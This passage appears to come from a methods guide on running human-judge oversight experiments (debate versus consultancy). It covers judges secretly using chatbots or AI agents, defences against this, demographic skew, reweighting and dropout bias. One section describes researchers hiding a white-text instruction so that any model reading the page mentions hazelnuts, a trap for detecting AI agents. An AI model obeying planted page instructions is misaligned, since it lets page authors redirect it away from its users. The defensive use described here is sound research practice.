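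These numbers may be accurate for what each company counted, but a research team can't use them to predict how many of its judges will be AI agents or will use a chatbot. The team would learn more from a pilot on its chosen platform.

Some surveys in NORC's review drew very few genuine responses. One team received 981 responses in four hours and judged three to be authentic. In a survey of US beekeepers, 4% of 2,622 responses were legitimate. According to the review, surveys that anyone with a link can enter are especially vulnerable. A paid judging task posted on social media carries the same risk, which is a good reason to recruit through accounts that somebody has checked.

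### Defences

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Several accounts, invented people | Verified people who use a chatbot | People whose phone, address or records don't match |
| Paste and keystroke logging | Text written elsewhere | Answers chosen with a click, questions photographed with a phone | People who dictate or draft in another program |
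| Hidden instructions | Models that receive the page's full text | Models that read screenshots or ignore the trap | People whose screen readers read out the hidden text |
| Images, audio and video | Simple copying of text | Models that can see and hear | People with poor sight, hearing or connections |
| Live video | Agents, people who don't match their ID | A second device out of view | People without a camera or a private room |
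| Supervised sessions | Nearly all outside help | Little, if the supervisor pays attention | People who live far away or can't come at set times |

Identity checks work best against false and duplicate accounts. The survey company Verasight requires a phone number from a major US carrier and details it can match to public records, such as voter registration or car ownership. It also expects people to answer from the place where they registered. A recent immigrant with a prepaid phone or a student who moves between two addresses could fail all of these tests. An impostor can also pay somebody with genuine papers to pass the check, as the account sellers described earlier show.

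Logging works well for written answers, since most people who use a chatbot paste its reply into the form. Prolific says its check for this behaviour has a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 98.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. For both figures to be true, at least about three in ten test responses must have come from AI users. If 9% of judges used a chatbot, as in the keystroke study, the check's precision would be at most about 94%.

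Judges in oversight experiments often give their verdict with a single click, so they have no need to paste in text from a language model. The team should therefore record when judges copy the debate as well as what they paste, and ask for a short typed reason. A judge can still photograph the screen instead of copying the text. Switching to another tab is weak evidence on its own, and Xu and Malkin found that it produced many false alarms and misses. The consent form has to mention this logging, because it records what people do on the page.

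Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked both on MTurk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had tampered with the page. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a language model. They recommend allowing paste and recording it, though they suspect a ban would work better on other platforms.

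Asking participants to answer without AI takes little effort and is worthwhile because it seems to stop some commercial agents. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four in 50 participants to none in 50 with such a request, but this difference could be due to chance. Rilla and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a model after being asked not to. A closing question about AI use is also worthwhile, since Perplexity's agent answered it accurately in 27 of its 28 completed surveys.

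Different methods tend to catch different people. After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text for any model reading the page to mention hazelnuts. Sixteen participants mentioned them, but only two of the sixteen had a low score on reCAPTCHA, a Google service that estimates whether a visitor is human. Several others passed every test but submitted identical nonsense. Combining methods finds more suspects, but it also flags more honest people. If three unrelated checks each flag 4% of honest people, and the team excludes anyone who fails any of them, it will lose 11.5% of its honest judges.

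Software that detects AI-written text is a poor basis for excluding participants. According to *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), existing detectors work better on long texts than on short survey answers, and patterns across all of a person's answers are more revealing. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares each answer with answers that models gave to the same question. Four of its seven datasets date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer flagged in them is almost certainly a false alarm. A team with similar old data can measure a text detector's false-alarm rate before using it.

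The team could make the same comparison with verdicts, giving each debate to several popular chatbots and looking for judges who make the same mistakes. However, an honest judge may choose the wrong answer because the dishonest debater was persuasive, and the same argument may have led the chatbot to the same answer. Excluding judges on this basis would remove the people whose mistakes the experiment is meant to study. The comparison is safer as a rough sign of how common chatbot use is across the sample.

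Using material that a chatbot can't easily read helps keep judges from consulting one, but less than it used to. Many models accept screenshots, so turning a debate into an image mainly adds a few seconds of work. If the debate is about a new, unpublished story, withholding the story from the judges also withholds it from their chatbots, but a chatbot can still assess the arguments in the transcript.

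Supervised sessions offer the best protection for small studies. A team that can't supervise everyone could randomly assign some judges to a supervised session and compare their accuracy with that of the rest. With 50 supervised and 150 unsupervised judges who each answer one question, the difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points, too wide to be useful. With 20 questions each, the margin could fall to about 3 points, or somewhat more because judges vary in skill. Supervision may also make people try harder, so a difference wouldn't prove that the unsupervised judges had cheated.

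### Judges under suspicion

Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen language-model use, 56.8% excluded the affected data and 38.6% rejected the workers' submissions. Rejection can deprive an innocent person of pay and future work, so a flag that may well be wrong shouldn't be enough to reject a submission. The team can pay everyone and decide during the analysis whose data to exclude.

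Dropping flagged judges can bias the comparison in the same way as late attention checks, so a paper should again give results with and without them, along with the number flagged under each protocol. It can also show how much hidden chatbot use would change the conclusion. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the accuracy of the judges who worked alone:

$$a = \frac{A - c\,m}{1-c}$$

where $A$ is the measured accuracy, $c$ is the share of judges who copied a chatbot, and $m$ is the chatbot's accuracy. If judges scored 72% and the chatbot scores 90%, the true figure is 70.2% with 9% copying and 67.5% with 20%. The team can repeat the calculation for each protocol with different values of $c$, and find out how uneven the copying would have to be to erase the difference between them.

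Outside help can be acceptable when the overseers being studied would also use it. A company may forbid its annotators to use other AI systems, but a customer who doubts a chatbot's advice may ask another chatbot. If the target overseer is such a customer, the team can give every judge the same assistant and record the conversations. It should then compare the judges' accuracy with the assistant's accuracy alone, since judges who do no better than their assistant add nothing to the oversight.

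## Demographic, language and education skew

Participants who are honest, attentive and work without outside help can still differ from the overseers a study is meant to represent. Volunteers on crowd platforms tend to have more education and more experience with AI than the public, and researchers' filters can widen the difference. A skewed sample usually gives the wrong accuracy figure for the target overseers, but it may still show which of two protocols works better.

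### Who is in the pools

*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives the most detailed recent profile of Prolific's US participants. In late 2024, the researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 Prolific users, recruited with the platform's "Representative Sample" option, and to 1,099 people from Ipsos and other panels. The panels recruited to match the census on education and income as well as age, sex, region and ethnicity.

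| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 32% | 28% |
| Aged 55 or over | 37% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 18% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| No high-school diploma | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Average politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Works with AI | 31% | 19% |

Prolific comes close on age, which has a quota, but includes almost no one who left school early. Teams that don't select the option may also get a sample skewed by age and ethnicity. The income figures look doubtful. Only 6% of the Prolific users reported $100,000 or more, compared with 47% of the Ipsos group, so one group may have reported personal income and the other household income.

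Participants' experience with AI may matter more in an oversight experiment than anything else in the table. People who often use chatbots may have learned to spot confidently stated mistakes or to trust every answer.

Outside the United States, Prolific recruits adults in most OECD countries, which are mainly rich, and in a few others such as Brazil, Croatia and South Africa. It does not recruit in India, China, Indonesia or Nigeria, and citizens of those countries can join only if they live in a country where it does. New participants mostly hear about the platform by word of mouth, which probably brings in more people like those already on it. Studies of AI often have a similarly narrow range of nationalities. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 56 of the 61 people who compared human and AI responses to moral dilemmas were from Britain, the United States,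 Canada, Australia or South Africa.

Language coverage is just as uneven. Osbourne (2026) reports in *What's New* that Prolific had over 330,000 participants active within 90 days. Its verified language specialists included more than 1,520 for Spanish but only about 35 for Gujarati, which tens of millions of people speak.

MTurk's demographics now matter only for interpreting older experiments, because Amazon permanently closed the platform on September 30, 2026, according to its notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. Herman et al. (2024) found that MTurk's users were younger, better educated and poorer than the national average. Contractor firms select people for each project, so their workers have no general demographic profile that a researcher could look up.

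### How ordinary filters add to the skew

Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotions, instead accepted only residents of Britain and the United States. Both rules are rough substitutes for testing whether people read English well. A first-language rule excludes a Dutch lawyer who reads English contracts all day, while a residence rule excludes everyone in Ireland but admits a recent immigrant to Britain who struggles with English. A short reading test measures reading ability more directly.

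Many teams also require a desktop or laptop computer, because long transcripts are hard to read on a phone. According to a summary of *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, about 70% of respondents used phones on Lucid and Forthright, the two panels that best matched the population, compared with fewer than 10% on the other platforms. A desktop-only rule would therefore exclude most people on the more representative panels, but few on platforms such as Prolific.

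Approval filters that require a minimum number of completed tasks exclude newcomers, and those that require 100% approval can exclude experienced participants. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), the median Prolific user had completed 523 earlier tasks. If honest participants had a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unfair rejection on each task, 41% of those with 523 submissions would have at least one rejection and fail the 100% requirement.

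Several mild filters can together greatly raise the share of graduates in a sample, because each one multiplies the odds that a participant is a graduate. Suppose 51% of a pool are graduates, and a language and device filter admits 80% of graduates and 60% of others. Graduates then make up 58% of those who remain. If a reading test passes 75% of these graduates and 50% of the others, the graduate share rises to 68%.

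The direction of a skew is not always easy to guess. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) recruited 21 people on Prolific who had a computer, fluent English and some teaching experience, then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over to balance the sample. Even so, only 14 of the 35 participants were men, and without the all-male group it would have been 7 of 28. Twenty of the 35 were Black, which was unexpected given the platform's US figures. Osbourne describes a new Prolific feature that shows the make-up of a participant group, so a team can catch surprises like this before launch.

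### When skew changes a comparison

Suppose graduates make up 70% of the judges in an experiment but 35% of the target overseers. With the help of a protocol, graduates reach 80% accuracy, 10 points above a baseline, and others reach 65%, 4 points above it. To reweight the results, the team averages the two groups using their shares of the target population.

| | Graduates | Others | Sample average | Reweighted average |
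|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the protocol | 80% | 65% | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Improvement over the baseline | 10 points | 4 points | 8.2 points | 6.1 points |

The sample overstates accuracy because graduates do better. It overstates the improvement for a different reason, which is that the protocol helps graduates more. If $s$ is the share of graduates in the sample, $t$ their share in the target population, and $\delta_G$ and $\delta_N$ the improvements for graduates and non-graduates, the error in the estimated improvement is

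$$(s-t)(\delta_G-\delta_N)$$

The error here is 0.35 × 6, or 2.1 points. If the protocol helped both groups by 10 points, the error would be zero regardless of how many graduates took part, but the accuracy figure would still be 5 points too high.

A skewed sample can reverse the ranking of two protocols only if graduates do better with one and non-graduates with the other. If debate beat consultancy by 10 points among graduates but lost by 6 among everyone else, it would lead by 5.2 points in a sample that is 70% graduates and trail by 0.4 in a target population that is 35% graduates.

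Few studies are large enough to detect whether a protocol helps one group more than another. In a sample with 70% graduates, reliably detecting the 6-point difference between graduates' and non-graduates' improvements takes about nine times as many judges as detecting the average improvement of 8.2 points. A study just large enough to show that debate works will therefore usually find no significant difference between the two groups, even if one exists.

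Survey experiments give some reason for optimism. *Generalizing toward nonrespondents* (2024) found broadly similar effects among eager and reluctant survey participants. The paper also gives the main condition for applying results to a wider population, which is that the sample must resemble the population on whatever changes the size of the effect.

That condition is easier to meet for some effects than others. The nine-platform comparison repeated two well-known experiments. One asked about public spending on either "welfare" or "the poor", and the other asked people to choose between a safe and a risky plan whose outcomes were described in different ways. The wording affected people's answers on every platform in both experiments. According to the summary, the effect of the word "welfare" also varied by party, race and age, but only in the more representative samples. The effect in the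 risky-choice experiment didn't vary between groups in any sample.

A debate about what a computer program does probably resembles the risky-choice experiment, while a debate about vaccines may be more like the welfare question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate's lead looked larger for mainstream judges than for sceptics, but the study could not establish the difference. Education or language could have a similar effect on any topic, because slow readers and people reading in a second language may struggle more with a debate's longer transcript, especially under a time limit.

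### What reweighting cannot repair

Weighting makes the members of an underrepresented group count for more, so it can't correct for a group that is missing altogether. In the AI-attitudes survey, 0.7% of the Prolific sample, about 11 people, had no high-school diploma, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample. To match the Ipsos share, each of those 11 people would have to count about 15 times, and one careless participant among them could noticeably change the result for the whole sample.

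Even moderate reweighting makes an estimate less precise. In the worked example, each graduate counts as half a person and each non-graduate as about 2.2. If judges in both groups vary equally, the effective number of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\dfrac{t^2}{s} + \dfrac{(1-t)^2}{1-s}}$$

where $n$ is the actual number of judges. With $s = 0.70$ and $t = 0.35$, 200 judges give about the same precision as 126 unweighted ones. A team that knows its target could save money by recruiting more non-graduates from the start.

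Weighting also requires the non-graduates in the sample to be like those outside it. People who join Prolific without a degree may enjoy reading and puzzles more than most non-graduates. Suppose debate improves their accuracy by 9 points but would improve ordinary non-graduates' accuracy by only 4. Reweighting would then give an average improvement of 9.4 points instead of the true 6.1.

Survey evidence suggests that weighting does not fully correct for skewed samples. Pew Research Center (2023) compared weighted results with high-quality government data on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work. Samples of online volunteers had twice the average error of panels that recruit people at random. In the AI-attitudes survey, Prolific and Ipsos respondents still differed significantly on 82% of the questions after weighting. For example, 57% of Prolific users supported a ban on developing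 sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos group.

The researchers then tested how much of the gap came from traits they had measured, including age, sex, income, politics and exposure to AI. These traits accounted for only 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. Adjusting for them would have widened the gap in how much of a mind people attributed to AI. Education may explain some of the remaining gap, because the Prolific weights did not include it and the published breakdown does not show its contribution.

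Crowd workers may also differ from other Americans in ways that studies rarely measure. Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer (2025), in *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents*, collected time diaries from MTurk and Prolific users because, they write, nobody had checked whether crowd workers spend their days the way other Americans do. Someone who does online tasks for hours a day may read a debate very differently from an office worker of the same age and education.

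Adjusting for several traits at once requires further assumptions. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, rated AI models using the preferences of 23,404 Prolific users in Britain and the United States. They adjusted each model's rating with census data:

$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \alpha\sum_{\text{traits}}\ \sum_{g} w_g\,u_g$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general rating, $u_g$ is how much more or less group $g$ likes it, $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The traits are age, ethnicity and politics. Because the formula adds their effects, it assumes that the difference between young and old people's ratings is the same among conservatives as among liberals. Adding groups for more combinations of traits would relax this assumption, but each group would contain fewer people.

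Census weights are also useless if the target overseers are professional annotators, since no census describes them. In that case, publishing accuracy, the effect of the protocol and the number of people for each group is most helpful, because readers can then apply their own weights. Psychologists have worried about unrepresentative participants for years but still describe them inconsistently, according to Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*.

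### Do people of different backgrounds judge AI differently?

Beck and colleagues tested this by showing 2,784 US Prolific users ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

Men were more accurate than women, people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than those under 35, and Black participants were less accurate than Asian American ones. These comparisons adjusted for attitudes to AI and time spent on the task, but not for education or first language, which may partly explain the differences. Beck and colleagues concluded that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer of its mistakes and were more accurate overall.

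That result doesn't show that sceptics are always better judges. The researchers measured accuracy on seven of the tables, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of them. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct figures would have lowered their accuracy far more.

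A sample that is unusually friendly to AI could distort a study in which the AI is usually right, yet barely affect a comparison of debate and consultancy. In a standard consultancy, judges who become more likely to believe every adviser gain as much from the honest ones as they lose to the dishonest ones. In a debate, a judge who trusts AI more has no reason to favour either debater. Such a sample would still affect the comparison if people who trust AI more also read less carefully.

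Petrova and colleagues studied preferences rather than accuracy. Each participant talked to two AI models at once about a topic they chose, then said which was better. Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank out of 28 in an age group differed from its rank in the whole sample by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Older people also declared more ties.

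Some of this movement is noise, because many of the models were too close to rank reliably. But noise should affect the results for ethnicity and politics too, so it probably doesn't explain why the figure for age is about twice as large. Participants also chose their own topics, which is a more serious problem. If younger people asked about technology and older people about health, the rankings may reflect how well the models handle each topic as well as who was judging. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to samples of this kind. The study did not recruit by education, so it can't show whether graduates prefer different models.

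*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found much less variation. Its 550 raters read short scenarios and chose the better of two actions, one of which displayed a certain trait. Raters chose the action with the trait at similar rates across all the recorded demographic groups. But similar averages can hide disagreement about particular scenarios, since two groups could each choose that action in half of the scenarios, but in opposite halves.

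### When disagreement is not error

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a participant who accepted the wrong emissions figure made a mistake, whatever their background. If one group makes more mistakes, researchers can look for the cause, improve the instructions or adjust the average. Questions about whether a response is offensive, kind or too blunt often have no correct answer, so a disagreement between older and younger people about them isn't an error to correct.

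Researchers used to combine several annotators' judgments into one "ground truth", even on subjective tasks. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) describes a significant shift in how recent work handles disagreement on these tasks. A majority vote can hide the views of a large minority. If 40% of the public consider a chatbot reply harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen people will call it harmful 35% of the time, and a majority of nine only 27% of the time. A larger panel therefore produces the label "harmless" more consistently, even though 40% of the public still disagree with it. Reporting how annotators split preserves that information, and reporting the split by group shows who objects.

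Many questions mix fact and value. Whether a chatbot's advice about a medicine is harmful depends partly on what the dose does to the body, which a pharmacologist can establish, and partly on how much risk a patient will accept. A team running an oversight experiment can score judges on the dose's effects, but it would have to decide whose values count before scoring them on acceptable risk. The team should therefore separate the two questions where it can.

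Casual conversations may also be a poor way to collect judgments of harm. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. They suggest that ordinary conversations seldom raise topics that would reveal a difference. Agreement between groups on such a question is therefore weak evidence that they share the same values.

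### Public samples and professional reviewers

A sample that resembles the public suits questions about public judgment, such as whether most people can spot a false medical claim or would find a reply offensive. No crowd platform quite provides one. Langer (2026), a pollster, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research's advice to avoid claims of "representativeness" for panels of online volunteers. Demographic quotas are still worth paying for when studying these questions, but a paper should name the traits the quotas covered.

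A sample that represents the public can be the wrong choice if the actual overseers will not be typical of the public. Suppose an AI company plans to employ overseers of whom 95% have degrees. Under the same invented results as before, a protocol that would improve the public's accuracy by 6.1 points would improve these overseers' accuracy by 9.7. The sample with 70% graduates therefore understates the benefit for the company, although it overstated the benefit for the public.

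Professional reviewers can also notice problems that users miss. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, compared the judgments of clinically trained annotators, ordinary people and language models instead of relying on what users liked. A therapist may worry that a reply encourages a harmful belief, even if the user enjoys it because it agrees with everything she says.

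Professionals have their own skews. They are more educated than most people an AI will advise, often share a training and a professional culture, and may come from only a few countries. Osbourne reports that Prolific's verified experts include over 700 doctors but only about 345 nurses, although most health systems employ more nurses than doctors. A panel drawn in proportion to that list would mostly reflect how doctors see care. Its members would be well qualified to judge whether a drug dose is safe, but less qualified to judge whether a frightened patient would understand the explanation.

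## No-shows, dropout and differential attrition

Some judges never turn up for the first session, and others leave during a session or between sessions, so the group a team analyses can differ from the one it recruited. Every loss costs money and reduces precision. Losing judges after they have been assigned to debate or consultancy can also create a false difference between the two conditions, just as excluding judges who fail a late attention check can. The team can put judges who failed a check back into the analysis because it has their answers, but it often has no answers from judges who quit.

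Participants in oversight experiments have many chances to drop out. In Michael and colleagues' study, data collection lasted from February to August, and participants took turns on a website in sessions that averaged about 1,000 words. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, or about nine contributions from three people, and if one person dropped out halfway, the other two had wasted their work.

Judges can also give up on a session without leaving it, and they then appear in the data as having finished. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. The researchers suspect they stopped early because reading another round took time and effort that the scoring rule didn't account for.

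### How many judges stay

Parrish and colleagues reported numbers for several stages of their single-turn debate study, which recruited judges on MTurk and argument writers on Upwork.

| Group | Stage | People | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot judges | Passed the long reading test, then did enough trial judging | 77 → 68 | 88% |
| Pilot judges | Qualified, then started | 57 → 55 | 96% |
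| Pilot judges | Started, then worked in all three rounds | 55 → 42 | 76% |
| Main judges | Qualified, then started | 249 → 194 | 78% |
| Main judges | Started, then did at least ten tasks in every condition | 194 → 102 | 53% |
| Main judges | Qualified for a paid follow-up survey, then completed it | 102 → 91 | 89% |
| Argument writers | Selected for a paid test, then completed it | 26 → 24 | 92% |

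Of the 57 qualified pilot judges, 74% worked in all three rounds. Another 13 started but missed at least one round, and the published count doesn't separate those who quit from those who skipped a round and came back. At the same rate, a team that wants 50 judges to complete every round would need to qualify about 68.

The 53% for the main study overstates dropout. MTurk workers choose how many tasks to do, and the team barred a few for failing catch trials. The supply of work was also limited. Three people judged each of the 1,472 questions in the released dataset under each of three conditions, or about 68 judgments per worker. Anyone who arrived late or worked slowly may have found little left to do.

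Only 4% of qualified pilot judges failed to start, compared with 22% in the main study. The pilot judges had already completed a round of trial judging, which may have removed the least committed people before the team counted anyone as qualified. The pilot group was also smaller and had earned more in bonuses, so the figures don't prove that trial judging caused the difference.

Dropout complicated one of the pilot's comparisons. The team gave judges 60 seconds per question in the first round, raised the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions in the second, and used 90 and 120 seconds in the third. Comparing 60 seconds with 120 therefore also compares the first round with the third, when the judges had more practice and some of the original group may have dropped out. Comparing 90 with 120 seconds within the third round avoids this problem.

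Dropout can also be mistaken for learning. Suppose 50 judges score 60%, another 50 score 80%, and half of the weaker group leaves. The average rises from 70% to 73% although nobody has improved. Parrish and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the main study by measuring improvement only among workers who had done at least 50 tasks in a condition. The departure of weaker judges is therefore unlikely to explain their gain of about 4 points, but the gain describes only workers persistent enough to do that many tasks.

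### When judges and protocols change together

Michael and colleagues began collecting human debates in February 2023, but they developed consultancy only in June and added AI debaters in July. They hired different people over the spring and summer as availability changed, and some participants worked much faster than others. All the consultancies therefore came late in the study and had a different mix of judges than the debates.

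A change like this can produce a difference between protocols that are equally good. Suppose the spring judges score 90% under either protocol and the summer judges score 75%. If 60% of the debates took place in spring, and the other debates and all the consultancies took place in summer, debate will score 84% and consultancy 75%. The study's actual results were 84% and 74%, so the researchers had good reason to check whether the change in judges accounted for the gap.

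They fitted a model in which the log-odds of a correct verdict depend on the protocol and on the judge:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_s + u_j + u_{sj}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that judge $j$ is right in setting $s$, and $\beta_s$ is the average effect of the setting. $u_j$ is the judge's general skill, and $u_{sj}$ is any extra skill or weakness in that setting. The estimated effect of human consultancy relative to human debate was −0.7, so the odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in consultancy as in debate.

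The unadjusted accuracies imply an effect of about −0.6, so adjusting for the judges did not shrink the gap. The adjustment raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.0487. This is decent evidence that the change of judges didn't create debate's advantage, although the p-value could easily have been above the usual 0.05 threshold if a few verdicts had been different.

The model corrects for changing judges less fully than its formula suggests. The 19 participants judged an average of about five of the 96 human consultancies each. With so little data per judge, the model pulls its estimate of each judge's skill towards the group average, so it removes only part of any real difference between judges. It also assumes that a judge's skill is unrelated to which protocols they worked under, which may not be true if the participants changed. A stricter check would use only people who judged under both protocols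 and compare each person's verdicts under one with their verdicts under the other.

Even that check would not remove the effect of time. Judges had much more practice with human debates than with consultancies, which probably favoured debate. But they judged the consultancies after months of experience with the stories, the website and dishonest arguments, which may have favoured consultancy. The team also ran regular feedback sessions late in the study, mostly about consultancy and AI debaters. Participants learned, for example, to demand more quotations and to confront a consultant with the case for the other answer. The published figures don't show which of these opposing effects was stronger.

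The choice of stories could also have changed over the months. Michael and colleagues compared the overall variation in verdicts with the variation within a single story or question. If some stories had been much easier than others, verdicts on the same story would have resembled each other, but they rarely did, and then only slightly. However, there were fewer than three sessions per story in every setting, so the check could have missed moderate differences.

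Who drops out matters more in some settings than in others. The model's estimates imply that judges one standard deviation below and above average would score about 79% and 90% in human debates. With an AI consultant, they would score roughly 52% and 97%, assuming general skill and skill in that setting are independent. The AI figures are rough because they come from only 76 sessions, but losing two or three of the best judges would probably still change the result much more with an AI consultant than in a human debate.

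Teams that have to add a protocol midway can keep assigning some judges to the old one. They can then base the main comparison on sessions run while both protocols were in use, and use the earlier sessions only to describe the old protocol.

### When one protocol loses more people than another

Differential attrition occurs when experimental conditions differ in how many participants drop out or in what kinds of people do. Like late exclusions, it can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable.

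Zhou and Fishbach (2016) showed in *The Pitfall of Experimenting on the Web* that dropout can create false effects. In online versions of standard psychology experiments, 30% to 50% of participants quit. The researchers then deliberately used dropout to produce absurd findings. In one experiment, imagining putting on eyeliner appeared to make people lose weight, because more men than women quit the task and the people who remained weighed less on average. In another, recalling a few happy events appeared to take more effort than recalling many, because people who found it hard to recall many tended to quit.

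The happy-events result is the closer parallel to an oversight experiment. If a protocol is so confusing that struggling judges quit, the judges who remain will be those who cope well with confusion, and the protocol will look better than it is.

Debate and consultancy often demand different kinds of work. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate judges only had to read, while consultancy judges also had to write questions to the AI. Someone who dislikes writing may drop out of consultancy but would have finished a debate. The paper doesn't report how many people started each task, so readers can't tell whether dropout differed between the two.

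Unaided baselines have a similar problem. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has reported that some software developers were unwilling to work without AI in its productivity experiments. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the developers were writing code rather than overseeing an AI. But judges in a naive-accuracy condition also have to work without AI, on questions chosen to be hard for them. Those who stay may be unusually confident or patient, which would make them a poor comparison group for judges with help.

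### How much dropout could change a result

Suppose a team assigns 100 judges to debate and 100 to consultancy, and each judges one question. In the debate group, 90 judges finish and 72 of them answer correctly. In the consultancy group, 75 finish and 54 of them answer correctly. The measured difference in accuracy depends on what the team assumes about the judges who dropped out.

| Assumption about people who left | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
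|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| All would have been wrong | 72% | 54% | 18 points |
| Half would have been right | 77% | 66.5% | 10.5 points |
| Wrong in debate, right in consultancy | 72% | 79% | −7 points |
| Right in debate, wrong in consultancy | 82% | 54% | 28 points |

The last two rows are the extremes, and without further assumptions the true lead could be anywhere between them. Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, can narrow this range. They apply only to judges who would finish under either protocol, and they assume that assignment affects dropout in only one direction. In the example, this would mean that everyone who finished the consultancy would also have finished a debate, while some who finished the debate would have quit a consultancy.

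Under this assumption, the 75 people who finished the consultancy would all have finished either protocol. The 90 debate finishers include about 75 such judges and about 15 who would have left a consultancy. The team can't identify those 15, so it calculates debate's accuracy twice, first without the 15 most accurate judges and then without the 15 least accurate.

1. If all 15 were right, removing them leaves 57 correct verdicts among 75 judges, or 76%. Debate leads by 4 points.
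2. If all 15 were wrong, removing them leaves 72 correct verdicts among 75 judges, or 96%. Debate leads by 24 points.

The bounds are therefore 4 and 24 points. More generally, if a share $r_D$ finishes debate and a smaller share $r_C$ finishes consultancy, the team removes a share

$$\frac{r_D - r_C}{r_D}$$

of the debate finishers. Here that is 0.15/0.90, or one sixth.

Both bounds are above zero, so dropout alone could not have produced debate's lead if the assumption holds. Chance still could have, because with 75 judges on each side, the margin of error around the lower bound is about 14 points, and the data are compatible with no difference.

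The assumption may fail in an oversight experiment. Some people will find a consultancy tedious, but others may be put off by a debate because it contains two conflicting arguments. Suppose that five of the 75 consultancy finishers would have quit a debate. Then only 70 judges would have finished whichever protocol they were assigned, and the team would have to remove 20 people from the debate group and five from the consultancy group. The bounds would widen to −3 and 30 points, so dropout could explain the entire lead.

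The bounds are much tighter when each judge answers more questions. A judge who answers one question is either right or wrong, so removing 15 people can change the average a great deal. Judges' scores over 20 questions are less extreme. If those scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13 points, removing the top or bottom sixth of the debate group changes its average by only about 4 points, so an 8-point lead would have bounds of about 4 and 12. But longer sessions make more people leave, so a team has to run a pilot to find out how many questions its judges will tolerate.

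### Protocols that need several people at once

A missing judge is a bigger problem when other participants are waiting. If each person turns up 85% of the time, a session that needs all four participants will go ahead only 52% of the time, whereas one that can start with any two of the four will go ahead 99% of the time.

Carro and colleagues used flexible group sizes in an experiment on discussion among judges. After reading a debate, two to four participants entered a chat room with a coordinator, one of the researchers, who encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. The paper doesn't give a rule for absences or the number of no-shows, though a group size of two to four allows for some absences. Everyone had already given a verdict on the debate before the discussion, so the team could have kept its debate data even if a discussion failed.

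The drawback of flexible groups is that attendance determines their size. If fewer people turn up late at night, the smallest groups will also contain the most tired judges. A team that wants to know whether larger groups judge better has to randomly assign the people who are present to groups of different sizes.

The researchers adjusted pay during the study, partly to get people to the live sessions on time. Pay averaged £17.50 an hour for discussions between people and £10.40 for discussions between one person and two language models, whose opening arguments were prepared in advance. That difference is a poor measure of the cost of punctuality, because judges who only read a debate, with no one waiting for them, earned £16.93 an hour.

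Live discussion may not have been worth the trouble here. Accuracy was 63.0% before people talked with each other and 62.2% afterward. The team also simulated groups of three by combining judges who had read the same debate at different times, and the majority verdicts of these groups were right 62.5% of the time. With 127 people in the live discussions, the team could have missed a modest benefit, but researchers who only want to combine several opinions can collect votes separately and avoid the scheduling problem.

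### Keeping judges, and losing them earlier

Over-recruitment is the simplest protection against having too few judges. If a live session needs ten judges and the show-up rate is 85%, inviting 14 people will bring at least ten of them 95% of the time. Inviting 12, which is ten divided by the show-up rate and rounded up, will do so only 74% of the time. The team should pay the spare judges for turning up, or they may not come again.

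Recruiting more people makes the results more precise but doesn't remove bias. If the team in the earlier example had kept recruiting until 100 judges finished each protocol, the paper would show two equal groups, and their accuracies would still be about 80% and 72%. Readers couldn't tell that a quarter of the people who started the consultancy protocol had quit. A paper therefore needs to report how many people the team assigned to each protocol, how many started and how many finished, including replacements for judges who quit.

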